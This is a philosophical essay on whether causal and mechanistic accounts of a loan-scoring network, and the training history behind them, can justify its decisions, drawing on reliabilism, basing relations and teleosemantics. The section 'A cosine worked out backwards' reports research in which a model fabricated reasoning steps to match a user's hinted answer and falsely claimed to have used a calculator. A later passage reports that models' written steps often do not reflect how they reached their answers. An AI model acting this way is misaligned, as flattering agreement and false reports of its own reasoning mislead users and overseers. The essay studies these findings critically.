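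"She missed two payments" is about the applicant and can count in favour of refusing her a loan, whereas "The missed-payments feature added 1.8 to the score" is about the network. It would be as odd for a bank to offer the second statement as its reason as for Othello to say that he was right to kill Desdemona because he believed she was unfaithful. The table may help the bank find its reason, but to justify the refusal the bank has to cite the missed payments themselves and say why they matter.

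How a network produced an answer can be a reason to trust it, as the modular addition network shows, and the normativist's claim has to allow for this. The facts in a mechanistic account may be reasons for something, but the account doesn't include the further fact that they are reasons, or what they are reasons for. The researcher and the shopkeeper had the same account of the network, but the researcher had a reason to accept the answer 37 and the shopkeeper had a reason to reject it.

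## How causal findings bear on whether a decision is justified

The researcher who used the cosine formula to check a sum cited a causal fact about a network as part of her justification. People arguing over a refused loan can cite such facts too. A finding about what caused the refusal may give the bank grounds for trusting its model, or take away grounds it seemed to have. It may also show which consideration the refusal was based on.

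### Goldman on reliable processes

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory of justification on causes. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he tries to state, without epistemic terms, when a belief is justified. He rules out terms such as "has good grounds" and "knows that" but allows "believes", "causes" and "is true". He also allows "is probable" if it refers to how often something happens.

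Goldman thinks "justified" is a term of appraisal, as any synonym would be, so he doesn't claim that such conditions give its meaning. He compares his project to the utilitarian view that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. That condition contains no ethical word, and a utilitarian can accept that it isn't what "right" means. So Goldman can grant Moore's point about meaning and still deny the ambitious version of step 3, that no set of factual statements settles whether something is justified.

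Goldman begins with conditions for justification that ignore what causes a belief, and finds counterexamples to each. On one condition, a belief is justified if the believer can't doubt it. But during the Watergate affair someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that he couldn't doubt Nixon's word whatever the evidence, and his belief wouldn't have been justified. On another, a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Goldman imagines a man called Humperdink, who learns from a bogus logician that any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies the rule to a statement whose seventh part is "I exist". Anyone who believes this statement must be right, since only someone who exists can believe anything. But Humperdink hasn't noticed that, and his belief is unjustified because he holds it only on the basis of a worthless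 rule.

In both cases the belief has a faulty cause, and Goldman concludes that a correct theory must take account of what produces and sustains a belief. The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* quotes a later summary in which he says that beliefs formed by highly reliable processes are justified and those formed by insufficiently reliable ones are not. A reliable process yields mostly true beliefs, as memory and eyesight usually do and wishful thinking doesn't. Unlike Sellars, Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that she is reliable, or even to be able to offer a justification.

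Suppose a bank officer believes the applicant will default because the model predicts it, and the model is usually right. On Goldman's view her belief is justified, and an attribution graph adds nothing to that justification, which depends only on how often the process gets the right answer. A graph can still be evidence about how reliable the process is, as the cosine formula was.

Rabinowitz's thesis, *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (2006), describes an objection to Goldman called the "clairvoyance problem", in which someone forms beliefs through a reliable power of clairvoyance and most of us still hesitate to call them justified. The watchman with the well-timed drug was in a similar position, and so is an officer who trusts an untested model that happens to be excellent, at least until she can cite evidence of its reliability.

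### Barn façades and the choice of region

Goldman had earlier described a driver with good eyesight who sees a barn in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the district is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to have stopped in front of a real one. Goldman thinks the driver doesn't know that it is a barn, because his way of recognizing barns is unreliable there.

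Brandom discusses this case in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He accepts Goldman's point that reliability depends on the surroundings, but asks how much of the surroundings we should count. Suppose façades fill the driver's county but are almost unknown in the rest of the state. The driver's method is then unreliable in the county but reliable in the state. If the other states are full of façades, it is unreliable across the country. The driver, the barn and the light are the same whichever region we choose, and none of them determines which one to use.

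Brandom thinks reliabilists are wrong to hope they can use reliability to explain knowledge without mentioning norms. On his account, calling the driver reliable means endorsing an inference from "He believes it is a barn" to "It is a barn". When we choose a region, we decide whether that inference is good enough to rely on.

The same difficulty arises when a bank assesses its model. Suppose the bank runs the model on old applications from people who received loans, since it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. It then looks at the borrowers whom the model would have refused:

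| Borrowers the model would have refused | Number | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% |
| With a steady income | 200 | 45% |
| With a steady income and two missed payments | 100 | 70% |
| With a steady income and two payments missed through the bank's own fault | 20 | 10% |

The applicant has a steady income and says the bank's system failed to collect her payments. If she is right, she belongs to all four groups. The bank will want to cite the 80%, and she will want to cite the 10%. We can't simply choose the narrowest group, because twenty people are too few to learn much from. If we kept narrowing, we would reach a group containing only her, and nobody knows the answer for her.

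Philosophers call the difficulty of saying which process produced a belief the "generality problem". For example, the officer's process could be trusting the model, or trusting the model about people with steady incomes. An attribution graph might seem to solve this problem, because it identifies the process that produced the bank's refusal of the applicant. The bank could use graphs to group past refusals by their internal causes, and put the applicant with borrowers whose scores depended mainly on missed payments. This grouping would be more principled than most.

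Knowing the mechanism wouldn't remove the need to choose which cases to count. Researchers have to decide how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same. They also disagree about mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two apparently valid accounts of the same model that contradict each other. But even if everyone agreed about the mechanism, Brandom's question would remain. The driver uses the same process in every region, so we could describe his visual system completely and still not know whether to count the barns in the county or in the state. Similarly, the bank couldn't use a graph of its model's mechanism to decide whether to test the model on borrowers from the last five years or from the last recession.

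A naturalist can reply that a fact can be relative and still be natural. A passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and physics describes both. In the same way, it may be a natural fact that the model is reliable for one group and unreliable for another. This reply shows that the barns alone don't refute naturalism. But the bank still has to act on one figure. If it wants only to avoid losses, it should use the group that gives the best forecast, which statisticians can help find. A regulator who thinks lenders owe each region or ethnic group an equally reliable model will insist on separate figures. The regulator and the bank might accept every number in the table and still disagree about which one should decide an application.

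### How a finding can undercut a reason

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason. Suppose a wall looks red. If a friend who painted it says it is white, she gives you a reason to think it isn't red. If she says instead that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall's looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red, though it still might be. Pollock called this second kind of information an undercutting defeater.

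Goldman saw that his theory had to allow for something similar. Later in the 1979 essay he imagines Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he lost his memory at the age of seven and that his apparent memories of that time are not real. Jones has every reason to believe them. Goldman thinks that if Jones ignores them and keeps trusting his memories, his beliefs are unjustified, even though good memory produced them. He therefore also requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. If a bank can produce an accurate graph in a few minutes and doesn't look, it may fail that requirement.

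Suppose the bank does look and finds that the typeface of the form contributed almost the whole margin towards refusal. Its reason for expecting a default was that the model is right 80% of the time. Most of those successes presumably came from cases where the model responded to debts and missed payments, so they now give little support to this prediction. The bank has lost its reason for thinking the applicant will default, though the graph gives it no evidence that she will repay.

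The finding undercuts the bank's reason only if typeface has nothing to do with repayment. The typeface may be one used by a broker who seeks out people with serious debts. If so, refusals that depend on it might also be right 80% of the time, and the bank could keep its reason. (Whether it is fair to refuse someone because of her broker is a separate question.) The graph would be the same in either case, so the bank needs other evidence to tell whether the finding undercuts its reason.

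A graph also can't undercut reasons that don't depend on the model. If the officer reads the file herself and sees that the applicant missed two payments, nothing inside the network makes those missed payments better or worse evidence. Discovering that the bank's own system failed on both dates would undercut that evidence, but this is a causal finding about the bank's system rather than the network.

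### Having a reason and acting on it

An officer may have a good reason to refuse a loan without refusing it for that reason. Suppose that Martin, the loan officer in the earlier dispute, knows about the customer's missed payments but also dislikes people from her neighbourhood. He refuses her the loan, and when she complains he mentions only the payments.

Donald Davidson made this difference central to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein then denied that reasons are causes. They thought that giving someone's reason makes sense of his action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we explain that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but pointed out that a person can have a reason and do what it favours without doing it *because* of that reason. Martin's refusal, for example, fits the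 pattern of a cautious lender whether or not caution led him to refuse. Davidson proposed that the reason a person acts on is the one that caused the action, and supported this mainly by challenging his opponents to explain the "because" in some other way. Some philosophers have since tried to explain it by what the agent was aiming at, but the causal view became the standard one.

Philosophers use a similar idea for beliefs, and call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, yet believe he is guilty because of his face. The evidence justifies what she believes, but she isn't justified in believing it, because she doesn't believe it on the basis of that evidence. If this is right, causes can affect whether a belief is justified even when everyone agrees about which reasons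 are good.

Keith Lehrer rejected the causal requirement, according to a note in Goldman's essay. In Lehrer's example, a lawyer believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. His faith in the cards leads him to re-examine the evidence, and he finds a complicated but sound proof of the client's innocence. The crime is so horrible that the proof alone couldn't keep him convinced without his faith in the cards. Lehrer thinks the lawyer has knowledge because he understands the proof. But the lawyer would have kept believing in his client's innocence even if the proof had contained a mistake, so it seems to be luck that his belief and the proof agree.

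The example may be more convincing for decisions than for beliefs. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that people's motives seldom determine whether what they do is permissible. On his view, Martin may have been permitted to refuse the customer if her file gave him good enough grounds, though she could still resent his contempt. Laws against discrimination are often stricter, because under them a decision's legality depends on what it was actually based on.

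It is hard to find out what moved Martin, who may not know himself, but the table of contributions lists what pushed the bank's model towards refusal. Missed payments contributed 1.8, while the debt ratio and the postcode together contributed 2.0. A letter telling the applicant that the bank refused her because of her missed payments would therefore mention a real cause but leave out more than half of what the labelled features contributed towards refusal. A graph of this kind could show that the decision didn't rest on the bank's stated reason, but whether it rested on a good reason would be a separate question.

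### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later saw that a reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the person acts. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slackens and the man falls. His want and belief caused his grip to loosen, and they would have been reasons for loosening it, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what kind of causal chain is needed for a person to act for a reason.

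A network could also have a deviant chain. Suppose the model tends to refuse long forms because many long forms in its training data were fraudulent, and the list of missed payments pushed the applicant's form on to a third page. If we only compare inputs with outputs, we will find that removing the missed payments changes the refusal to an approval, and may conclude that the model based its refusal on them. An accurate graph would show that their influence passed through a feature for long forms. An equally long list of charitable donations would have had the same effect. In this respect, a graph is much better evidence about the basis of a decision than a comparison of inputs with outputs.

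A naturalist could try to use such tests to define the right kind of chain, proposing that the refusal rests on the missed payments in the right way if their influence would shrink when they were fewer, older or caused by someone else. Researchers could check this by changing the form and redrawing the graph. This seems a promising way to rule out the chain through the form's length. But deciding that the influence ought to shrink when the payments are older, and needn't when the form is shorter, relies on a view about why missed payments are a reason to refuse a loan.

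### Davidson on mental events

Whether a graph could identify a reason also depends on how descriptions of reasons relate to descriptions of physical events. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson defends three claims that seem inconsistent. The first is that mental events cause physical events, as when a decision leads someone to raise her arm. The second is that a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers every cause and its effect. The third is that no strict law lets us predict or explain mental events.

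Davidson reconciles the claims by using an idea McDowell also uses, that an event falls under a law only under a description. If a decision caused an arm to rise, some strict law must cover the two events under some description. There are no strict laws about decisions described as decisions, so the description must be physical, which makes the decision a physical event. But no strict law connects descriptions in terms of decisions with physical descriptions. Davidson's reason, which McDowell took from him, is that we describe people's beliefs and decisions to make sense of them, which is not an aim of physics.

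Suppose the model's refusal can rest on a reason. On Davidson's view, the graph could then describe the same event in which the missed payments led to the refusal. But no strict law would let us infer "the refusal rested on the missed payments" from "pattern 4417 was active". Researchers would have to interpret the pattern by finding out when it is active, what changes when they suppress it, and whether their interpretation makes sense of the network's other behaviour. Davidson allows for rough generalisations, so their interpretations might be dependable, and the graph, once interpreted, could help identify the basis of a decision.

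Critics such as Jaegwon Kim object that on Davidson's account only physical properties make a causal difference. Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note breaks a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Someone might likewise say that the numbers in pattern 4417 raise the score for "refuse", and that their standing for missed payments makes no difference. Davidson replied that one event causes another however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which description makes the difference. Few of his critics were satisfied, since the glass does seem to break because of the soprano's pitch and not because of what her words mean.

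### A cosine worked out backwards

Language models often write out steps before giving an answer, and readers naturally assume the answer rests on those steps. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the steps depended on the answer instead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, by 5. In one version, the user added that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

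According to the attribution graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's hint by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. To check this, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the circuit, and the activity of the features that depended on it fell. When they suppressed the features for the 4, the 5 or the division, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the hint, the model produced steps that led to whatever answer the user suggested. They also varied the hint on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. It found the right root every time and ended with the right answer, although it sometimes wavered over the hint.

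When the user gave no hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing, though they grant that their method may have missed something. When the user did give a hint, they couldn't explain why the model used it, because their graphs held attention patterns fixed. They also knew roughly what they were looking for and had made up the problems themselves, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in ordinary use.

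The model's written solution gives 0.8 as the reason for 4, but inside the network, the 4 helped produce the 0.8. The correct cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees. A different hint might have led the model to the right cosine by the same route, but the solution would have been no better supported.

The user wanted to check his answer, so he would naturally treat the model's agreement as evidence for it. How much it is worth depends on how much more likely the model is to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. If it agrees with every suggestion, then

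$$\frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{hint right})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{hint wrong})} = 1$$

and its agreement should leave his confidence where it was. So here the finding about the basis of the answer is also an undercutting defeater. An officer who asks the bank's model to confirm her suspicion that an applicant is a bad risk could be misled in the same way, and the fluent reasons she gets back might persuade the applicant too. We don't strictly need a graph to discover this, since changing the hint already shows that the answer follows it. The graph adds an explanation of how.

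More recent evidence mostly concerns written steps, not graphs. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes a 2025 study in which 30 to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that some well-known criticisms of such models, published by researchers at Apple, were wrong and resulted from a quirk of training that newer models don't share. He was defending the models' ability to solve problems, which they could have even if their written steps are a poor guide to how they do it. The results of the two studies fit what Lindsey and colleagues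 found, but they don't test the backwards division. The evidence for that still comes from a handful of prompts and one model.

### Reasons that others can examine

If the written steps may mislead, an applicant might hope that an analysis of the network would give her reasons she could examine. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, denies that such analyses can do this in science. Scientists have to trust one another, she notes, because none of them can check everything their colleagues do. She takes trust to be more than reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays us and doesn't just disappoint us, as a rope that breaks would. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues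 that many AI systems are too complex for anyone to do this.

Uwe Peters disagreed, and Koskinen replied to him in 2024. Peters (2024) quotes a passage from her reply in *Living with Uncertainty*. In that passage, she says that analyses by explainable AI (methods that try to explain the outputs of opaque systems) don't provide "justificatory reasons" because they don't allow researchers, even in theory, to check whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable.

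Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the amyloid plaques and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her earlier classifications were highly accurate. These are strong public reasons, although no one, including her, can say exactly what went on in her mind. Peters argues that if we had to know that, we couldn't trust any scientist. He thinks explainable AI can offer similar reasons. Widely used tools estimate how much each part of an input mattered to an output, so they can show whether race or gender influenced it. Developers can test those estimates by masking the parts a tool highlights or comparing several tools.

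His comparison works well for the radiologist's training and record, since a bank can publish the same kind of information about its model. It works less well for the plaques she points to, which are something in the patient's brain that other doctors recognise as a sign of the disease. A tool that highlights part of a scan shows only that this part influenced the output, so doctors have to look for themselves to see whether it contains plaques. If it does, the highlighted region may lead them to the same reason the radiologist gave, but their own knowledge of the disease makes it a reason. The same applies to Peters's example of an unhelpful classification. He says that a map highlighting irrelevant features is a sign that something is wrong, but doctors can read it that way only if they already know what is relevant.

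Koskinen's denial is too strong if the analysis is accurate. A regulator who cites the postcode's 0.9 against the refusal is giving a public reason, and has checked at least one thing that bears on whether the refusal is acceptable. Koskinen worries mainly about opacity, and an accurate graph would largely remove that worry, though she would still be right that an evaluator needs more than the graph.

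Peters doesn't claim otherwise. Koskinen had read him as saying that researchers need only verify that a system is reliable. Peters replies that he also requires experts to validate it, scientists to help design it, developers to monitor it, and explanations to be sufficiently faithful to how it works. He says that how faithful they must be depends on what is at stake, and that scientists and developers will have to decide this together. They would be making the same sort of choice that the bank and its regulator make when choosing a group of borrowers.

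*Of Opaque Oracles*, a paper forthcoming in the journal Synthese, offers a different answer to Koskinen, arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust she describes. Its example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biochemists can measure a protein and compare it with the prediction, so they can learn how far to rely on the program even if nobody understands it. A bank can't do this for the people it refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid the loan. It therefore has more need than the biochemists to know what its model's prediction rested on.

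## Whether training gives a network norms of its own

An attribution graph for one loan application does not show how the network got its weights, and some naturalists would look for norms in that history. We say that a heart ought to pump blood, and biologists explain this by the heart's evolutionary history. Animals have hearts today because hearts that pumped blood kept earlier animals alive. If training is enough like natural selection, parts of a network may also have functions that they can fail to perform, whatever anyone thinks of them.

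### Behaving as one does because of a norm

Sellars held that norms are logically irreducible but causally reducible. O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, traces the causal claim to an essay from the mid-1950s in which Sellars separates two questions about the role of a word. One is how people ought to use the word, which nobody can answer without terms such as "means". The other is what causes people to make a certain sound and what happens when they do, like a chemist's question about the role of hydrochloric acid in electrolysis. Sellars thought that someone could in principle answer the causal question without normative terms. An anthropologist could explain all the social life of Borneo this way, including the islanders' habit of telling one another what they ought to do.

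Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who studied with Sellars, illustrates the idea with the German word "rot". O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, quotes her as saying that we can describe how Germans respond to things with this word, and how their parents trained them to, without ever saying that "rot" means red. On her view, the facts about responses and training make it true that "rot" means red. But a teacher who says so to a class is getting the pupils to use "rot" as they already use "red", not reporting those facts. O'Shea accepts this but adds that someone who had no idea what people do with the word "means" wouldn't know which of their habits to explain.

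Sellars also had to explain how anyone learns a language. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he argues that it can't be by learning to obey the language's rules. A learner can obey a rule only if she understands it, and a rule is itself a piece of language, so she would already have to know a language. Merely conforming to the rules isn't enough either, as the case of thunder and lightning showed.

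Sellars illustrates a third possibility with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar turns and wiggles in a dance that directs other bees to it. No bee has the dance in mind, yet each wiggle occurs because it belongs to the dance. Hives whose bees danced the whole pattern found more food, so bees today inherit nervous systems that produce it. Sellars later called this pattern-governed behaviour. Auerbach's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition, under which a creature's behaviour shows the pattern because something has "selectively reinforced" its tendency to produce it, and not because the creature intends it.

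The boy who calls grass "green" before he has any notion of standard conditions fits the definition. His parents smiled when he did so and corrected him when he called a tomato green, because they accept a norm for using the word. So he speaks as he does because the norm exists, although he couldn't follow it as a rule.

In his later work Sellars described the two sides of this training with two kinds of rule. Some rules say what someone ought to *do*, and only a person who understands such a rule can obey it. Others say how things ought to *be*. For example, a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock doesn't obey this rule, but if it strikes late, someone ought to repair it. Similarly, it ought to be the case that toddlers say "green" of grass and not of tomatoes, so parents ought to correct them.

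### The network and its trainers

A neural network learns by correction as well. During training, a program feeds the bank's model an old application and compares its output with what a loan officer decided. The program then changes the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the officer's decision. After many thousands of changes, the model's outputs follow a pattern because training strengthened the tendencies that produced it. This is pattern-governed behaviour by the 1974 definition. If the bank's staff chose the old applications because they thought the officers had applied the lending policy correctly, the model also behaves as it does partly because a norm exists.

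But a clock also strikes on time because a clockmaker who knew when it ought to strike adjusted it until it did. The rule about what ought to be done applies to the people who train the network, as it does to the clockmaker, rather than to the network itself. So if we say only that a network's outputs are as they ought to be, and that someone made them so for that reason, we haven't yet distinguished the network from a clock.

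Sellars distinguished children from clocks because a child who has learned "green" by correction grows into someone who understands the rule, corrects other children and checks her own words. Nothing in the loan model's training corresponds to this. But the bees are a problem for anyone who concludes that the model has only borrowed norms. Nobody trained the bees or held any rule about their dance, yet a bee that sends the hive to an empty field seems to have got something wrong. If natural selection can produce a standard without a teacher, perhaps other processes can too.

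### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan developed this thought into a theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Its basic notion is proper function. A heart comes from a line of copies, because animals inherit the genes for hearts like their parents'. Earlier hearts in the line pumped blood, and their pumping helps to explain why the line continued and why this heart exists. Pumping blood is therefore its proper function. Earlier hearts also made a noise, but the noise doesn't explain why there are still hearts.

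A thing can have a proper function that it can't perform. A deformed heart that has never pumped still ought to pump, because of its ancestry. Nor does a thing have to perform its function often. Very few sperm reach an egg, but their function is to fertilise one, because the few that did so are the reason there are more sperm. Millikan's theory therefore allows for mistakes, whereas a record of behaviour alone doesn't. The function of a bee's dance is to send other bees to nectar, so a dance that points to an empty field is wrong even if the bee performed it well.

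Proper functions also cover situations that have never come up. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. If one sits on a tartan rug, its skin ought to turn tartan, even though no chameleon's skin ever has and this one's won't. Millikan calls such functions "derived" and uses them to extend her theory to what individuals learn. In a passage that O'Shea quotes, she compares a person to a computer that is both programmed and run by stimulation of the nerves. Evolution has given people mechanisms for acquiring concepts and making inferences, and the particular concepts they acquire get their functions from those mechanisms.

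On this basis Millikan tries to answer Kripke's sceptic, who pointed out that past behaviour always fits more than one rule. Her example is the male hoverfly, which catches a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. His ancestors' turns fit the rule that takes a fly to the female, but they also fit any number of strange rules that agree with it in every chase so far and differ in the next. Millikan picks out the first rule because it explains his ancestors' success, since they reproduced by catching females. The sceptic asked only which rules fit what they did. She agrees with Brandom that norms go beyond anyone's dispositions, and thinks that history supplies the rest.

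This improves on an appeal to regularities, but it requires us to be able to say which feature of the past is explanatory.

### Dretske's learned functions

Dretske's theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), may suit neural networks better, because it begins with learning. Some things indicate others whether or not anyone interprets them, as the number of rings in a tree indicates its age. This kind of indication can't be mistaken. If a tree in an odd climate grew two rings a year, its rings wouldn't indicate the wrong age, because they wouldn't indicate its age at all.

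Dretske appeals to learning to explain how indication can give rise to states that can be mistaken. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and is sick. Seeing the butterfly put the jay's brain into a state that indicates orange wings with black veins. Because that state indicates something the jay needs to avoid, learning connects it to the movement of turning away. The state has now acquired a function in controlling the jay's behaviour because of what it indicates. If an injury later causes the same state when there is no butterfly, the state misrepresents the jay's surroundings.

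Dretske separates two kinds of cause. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ringing. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, the reason that pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. In the jay, the brain state triggers the turning away. What the state indicates is part of the structuring cause, since it explains why that state came to produce that movement.

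This gives Dretske an answer to his own example of the soprano, whose voice breaks a glass whatever her words mean. If the loan model resembles the jay, what pattern 4417 stands for does make a difference. The pattern raises the score for "refuse" today because it indicated missed payments during training.

Dretske thinks that evolution alone can't do this for an individual. An insect that inherits all its wiring acts as it does because that wiring worked for its ancestors, and what its own states indicate has never changed that wiring. Learning changes the individual that learns. On this point the loan model has a better claim to norms of its own than such an insect, because training changed the model's own weights.

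### What gradient descent keeps

The usual method of training is gradient descent. It lowers the loss $L$ on the training data by changing every weight $w$ according to the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if $w$ rose a little, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would increase the loss, the rule lowers it, and the other way round.

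Take a simplified loan model in which a feature for a certain postcode has the value 1 or 0 and adds directly to the margin for "refuse". Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "refuse" for an applicant from the postcode. With the standard loss, each past refusal from there raises the feature's weight by $\eta(1-p)$, and each approval lowers it by $\eta p$. The two effects balance when $p$ equals the share of such applicants whom the officers refused. Suppose that the officers refused 71% of applicants from this postcode, but only 50% of similar applicants from elsewhere. If the model gives the others an even chance, the weight will settle at about

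$$\ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.9$$

which is the postcode's contribution in the table that the applicant saw.

Dretske's steps apply quite closely to this case. The feature indicates the postcode, training connected it to "refuse" because this brought the outputs nearer to the officers' decisions, and it now has the function of signalling that an applicant lives there. It malfunctions if it becomes active when a form gives the postcode only as a former employer's address, since the model then adds 0.9 as though the applicant lived there. Given the training history, a naturalist can call this a false alarm.

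Millikan's theory fits less well, because gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights rather than breeding many networks and letting the best ones multiply. Garson, whose strict view of mechanisms requires a process of selection, has proposed that parts of one individual can acquire functions if some of them persist at the expense of others, as connections in a developing brain do. Something similar happens in many training programs, which shrink every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, after the general method had taken over, this shrinking gradually removed the parts that had memorised examples.

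Not every part of a network comes from such a process. Some weights stay close to their random starting values, and others change as a side effect, so we need evidence about training before saying that a feature has a function. Researchers can get this evidence by saving copies of the network as it trains, whereas biologists usually have no comparable record of how the heart evolved. It therefore seems reasonable to grant the naturalist that some parts of trained networks have functions in the sense that hearts do, and can fail to perform them. Anyone who counts training as part of the mechanistic account should also grant that the account can describe malfunctions.

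### The postcode penalty as a working function

The model learned from past refusals in which officers penalised people from the applicant's postcode, so when the feature adds 0.9 because the applicant lives there, it is doing what training shaped it to do. If the bank's engineers set its weight to zero to comply with a new law against considering postcodes, they stop the feature from performing its function. They have then damaged the feature by the standard of training, but improved the model by the standard of what lenders owe applicants.

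A naturalist will probably say that we have looked at the wrong function. The bank bought the model to find applicants who wouldn't repay, not to imitate its officers, and Millikan holds that tools get functions from the purposes of the people who make them. If postcode has nothing to do with repayment, then a penalty for it prevents the model from doing what the bank wanted, and we can criticise the penalty for that. This answer is fair and often useful, but the criticism now depends on the bank's purpose, and banks can have bad purposes. If the managers had wanted to avoid lending to people from that neighbourhood, the penalty would serve both their purpose and the function that training gave the model, and the applicant would have a stronger complaint than before.

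The example points to a more general difficulty, which is that some standards aren't the kind one meets by having good reasons. A failing heart falls short of the standard for hearts, but it isn't unreasonable, and a healthy heart has no grounds for beating. A cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest is doing what natural selection shaped it to do, but this doesn't justify the loss of the eggs.

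Millikan can reply that beliefs differ from hearts, because the mechanisms that produce beliefs have the function of producing true ones. Perhaps a belief is justified when such a mechanism produces it in the proper way. But natural selection favors what is useful, which is not always what is true. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 500. If one rustle in a hundred comes from a predator, then over a hundred rustles an animal that always runs loses 100 units and one that always stays loses 500. A mechanism that makes the animal run each time therefore works well. If it does so by making the animal believe that there is a predator, the belief is unsupported every time and false 99 times in a hundred.

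Millikan needn't agree that this is a belief. She thinks the simplest signals both describe and command, and "run" is a sensible command here. But people do form beliefs about danger on poor evidence, no doubt for similar evolutionary reasons. To exclude those beliefs, she would have to say that only mechanisms whose function is to produce true beliefs confer justification. Her theory would then be close to Goldman's, with reliability in past conditions in place of reliability in general. It would also still apply only to beliefs. A bank's refusal is a decision, which isn't true or false, so we can't use the function of producing truths to judge whether the bank was right to refuse.

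O'Shea's view leaves room for both biological and social norms. He reads Sellars as holding that natural selection allows animals' sensory states to be correct or incorrect, while conceptual thought is subject to norms of reasoning that people maintain among themselves. He describes Brandom as having social norms "all the way down" and Millikan as having biological norms "all the way up", and doubts that either needs to go so far. He admits that Sellars never finished explaining how people come to have norms of reasoning. Even Brandom says that people need only reliable dispositions to respond, not special powers, to give and ask for reasons, though he doesn't reduce the norms to these dispositions.

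If we adopt O'Shea's division, pattern 4417 may misrepresent an applicant's payments, but it doesn't follow that the model has good or bad reasons for refusing her. The argument from training seems to support no more than this so far. This still matters, because a malfunction gives an applicant a complaint against the bank that she doesn't have when a feature works as training shaped it.

### One training history, several functions

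A second problem is what the function is. In a 1986 essay on misrepresentation, Dretske discusses marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Those in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north. Because the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards there, the magnets take them down to water with less oxygen. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets take them up to the surface, where they die.

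It isn't clear that anything has malfunctioned. The magnets failed if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but if it is to indicate magnetic north, they worked and the bacteria were in an unlucky place. The history of the species fits both descriptions. The magnets helped earlier bacteria because they indicated north and north was the way to safer water.

Training produces the same uncertainty. The network in the shop's till learned from examples that rewarded only addition modulo 113. Imagine another network that can give answers above 112 but learned only from pairs of numbers with a sum below 113, where ordinary and modular addition give the same answers. If it later gives 37 for 100 + 50, we can't tell from its history of error whether it has malfunctioned. Millikan's question about what explains success doesn't help either, because the network succeeded by matching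 the answers in the data. The person who prepared those answers was probably adding in the ordinary way, but if we appeal to that, the standard comes from her.

The function of the postcode feature is even harder to determine, because several facts may explain why the network learned it. Perhaps most people in that postcode belong to an ethnic minority, and the officers disliked lending to them. The feature's function could then be to detect the postcode, members of the minority, or people whom the officers would have refused. Someone outside the minority, whom the officers would gladly have approved, moves into the postcode and applies. The feature becomes active, which is correct if its function is to detect the postcode but a false alarm if its function is either of the other two.

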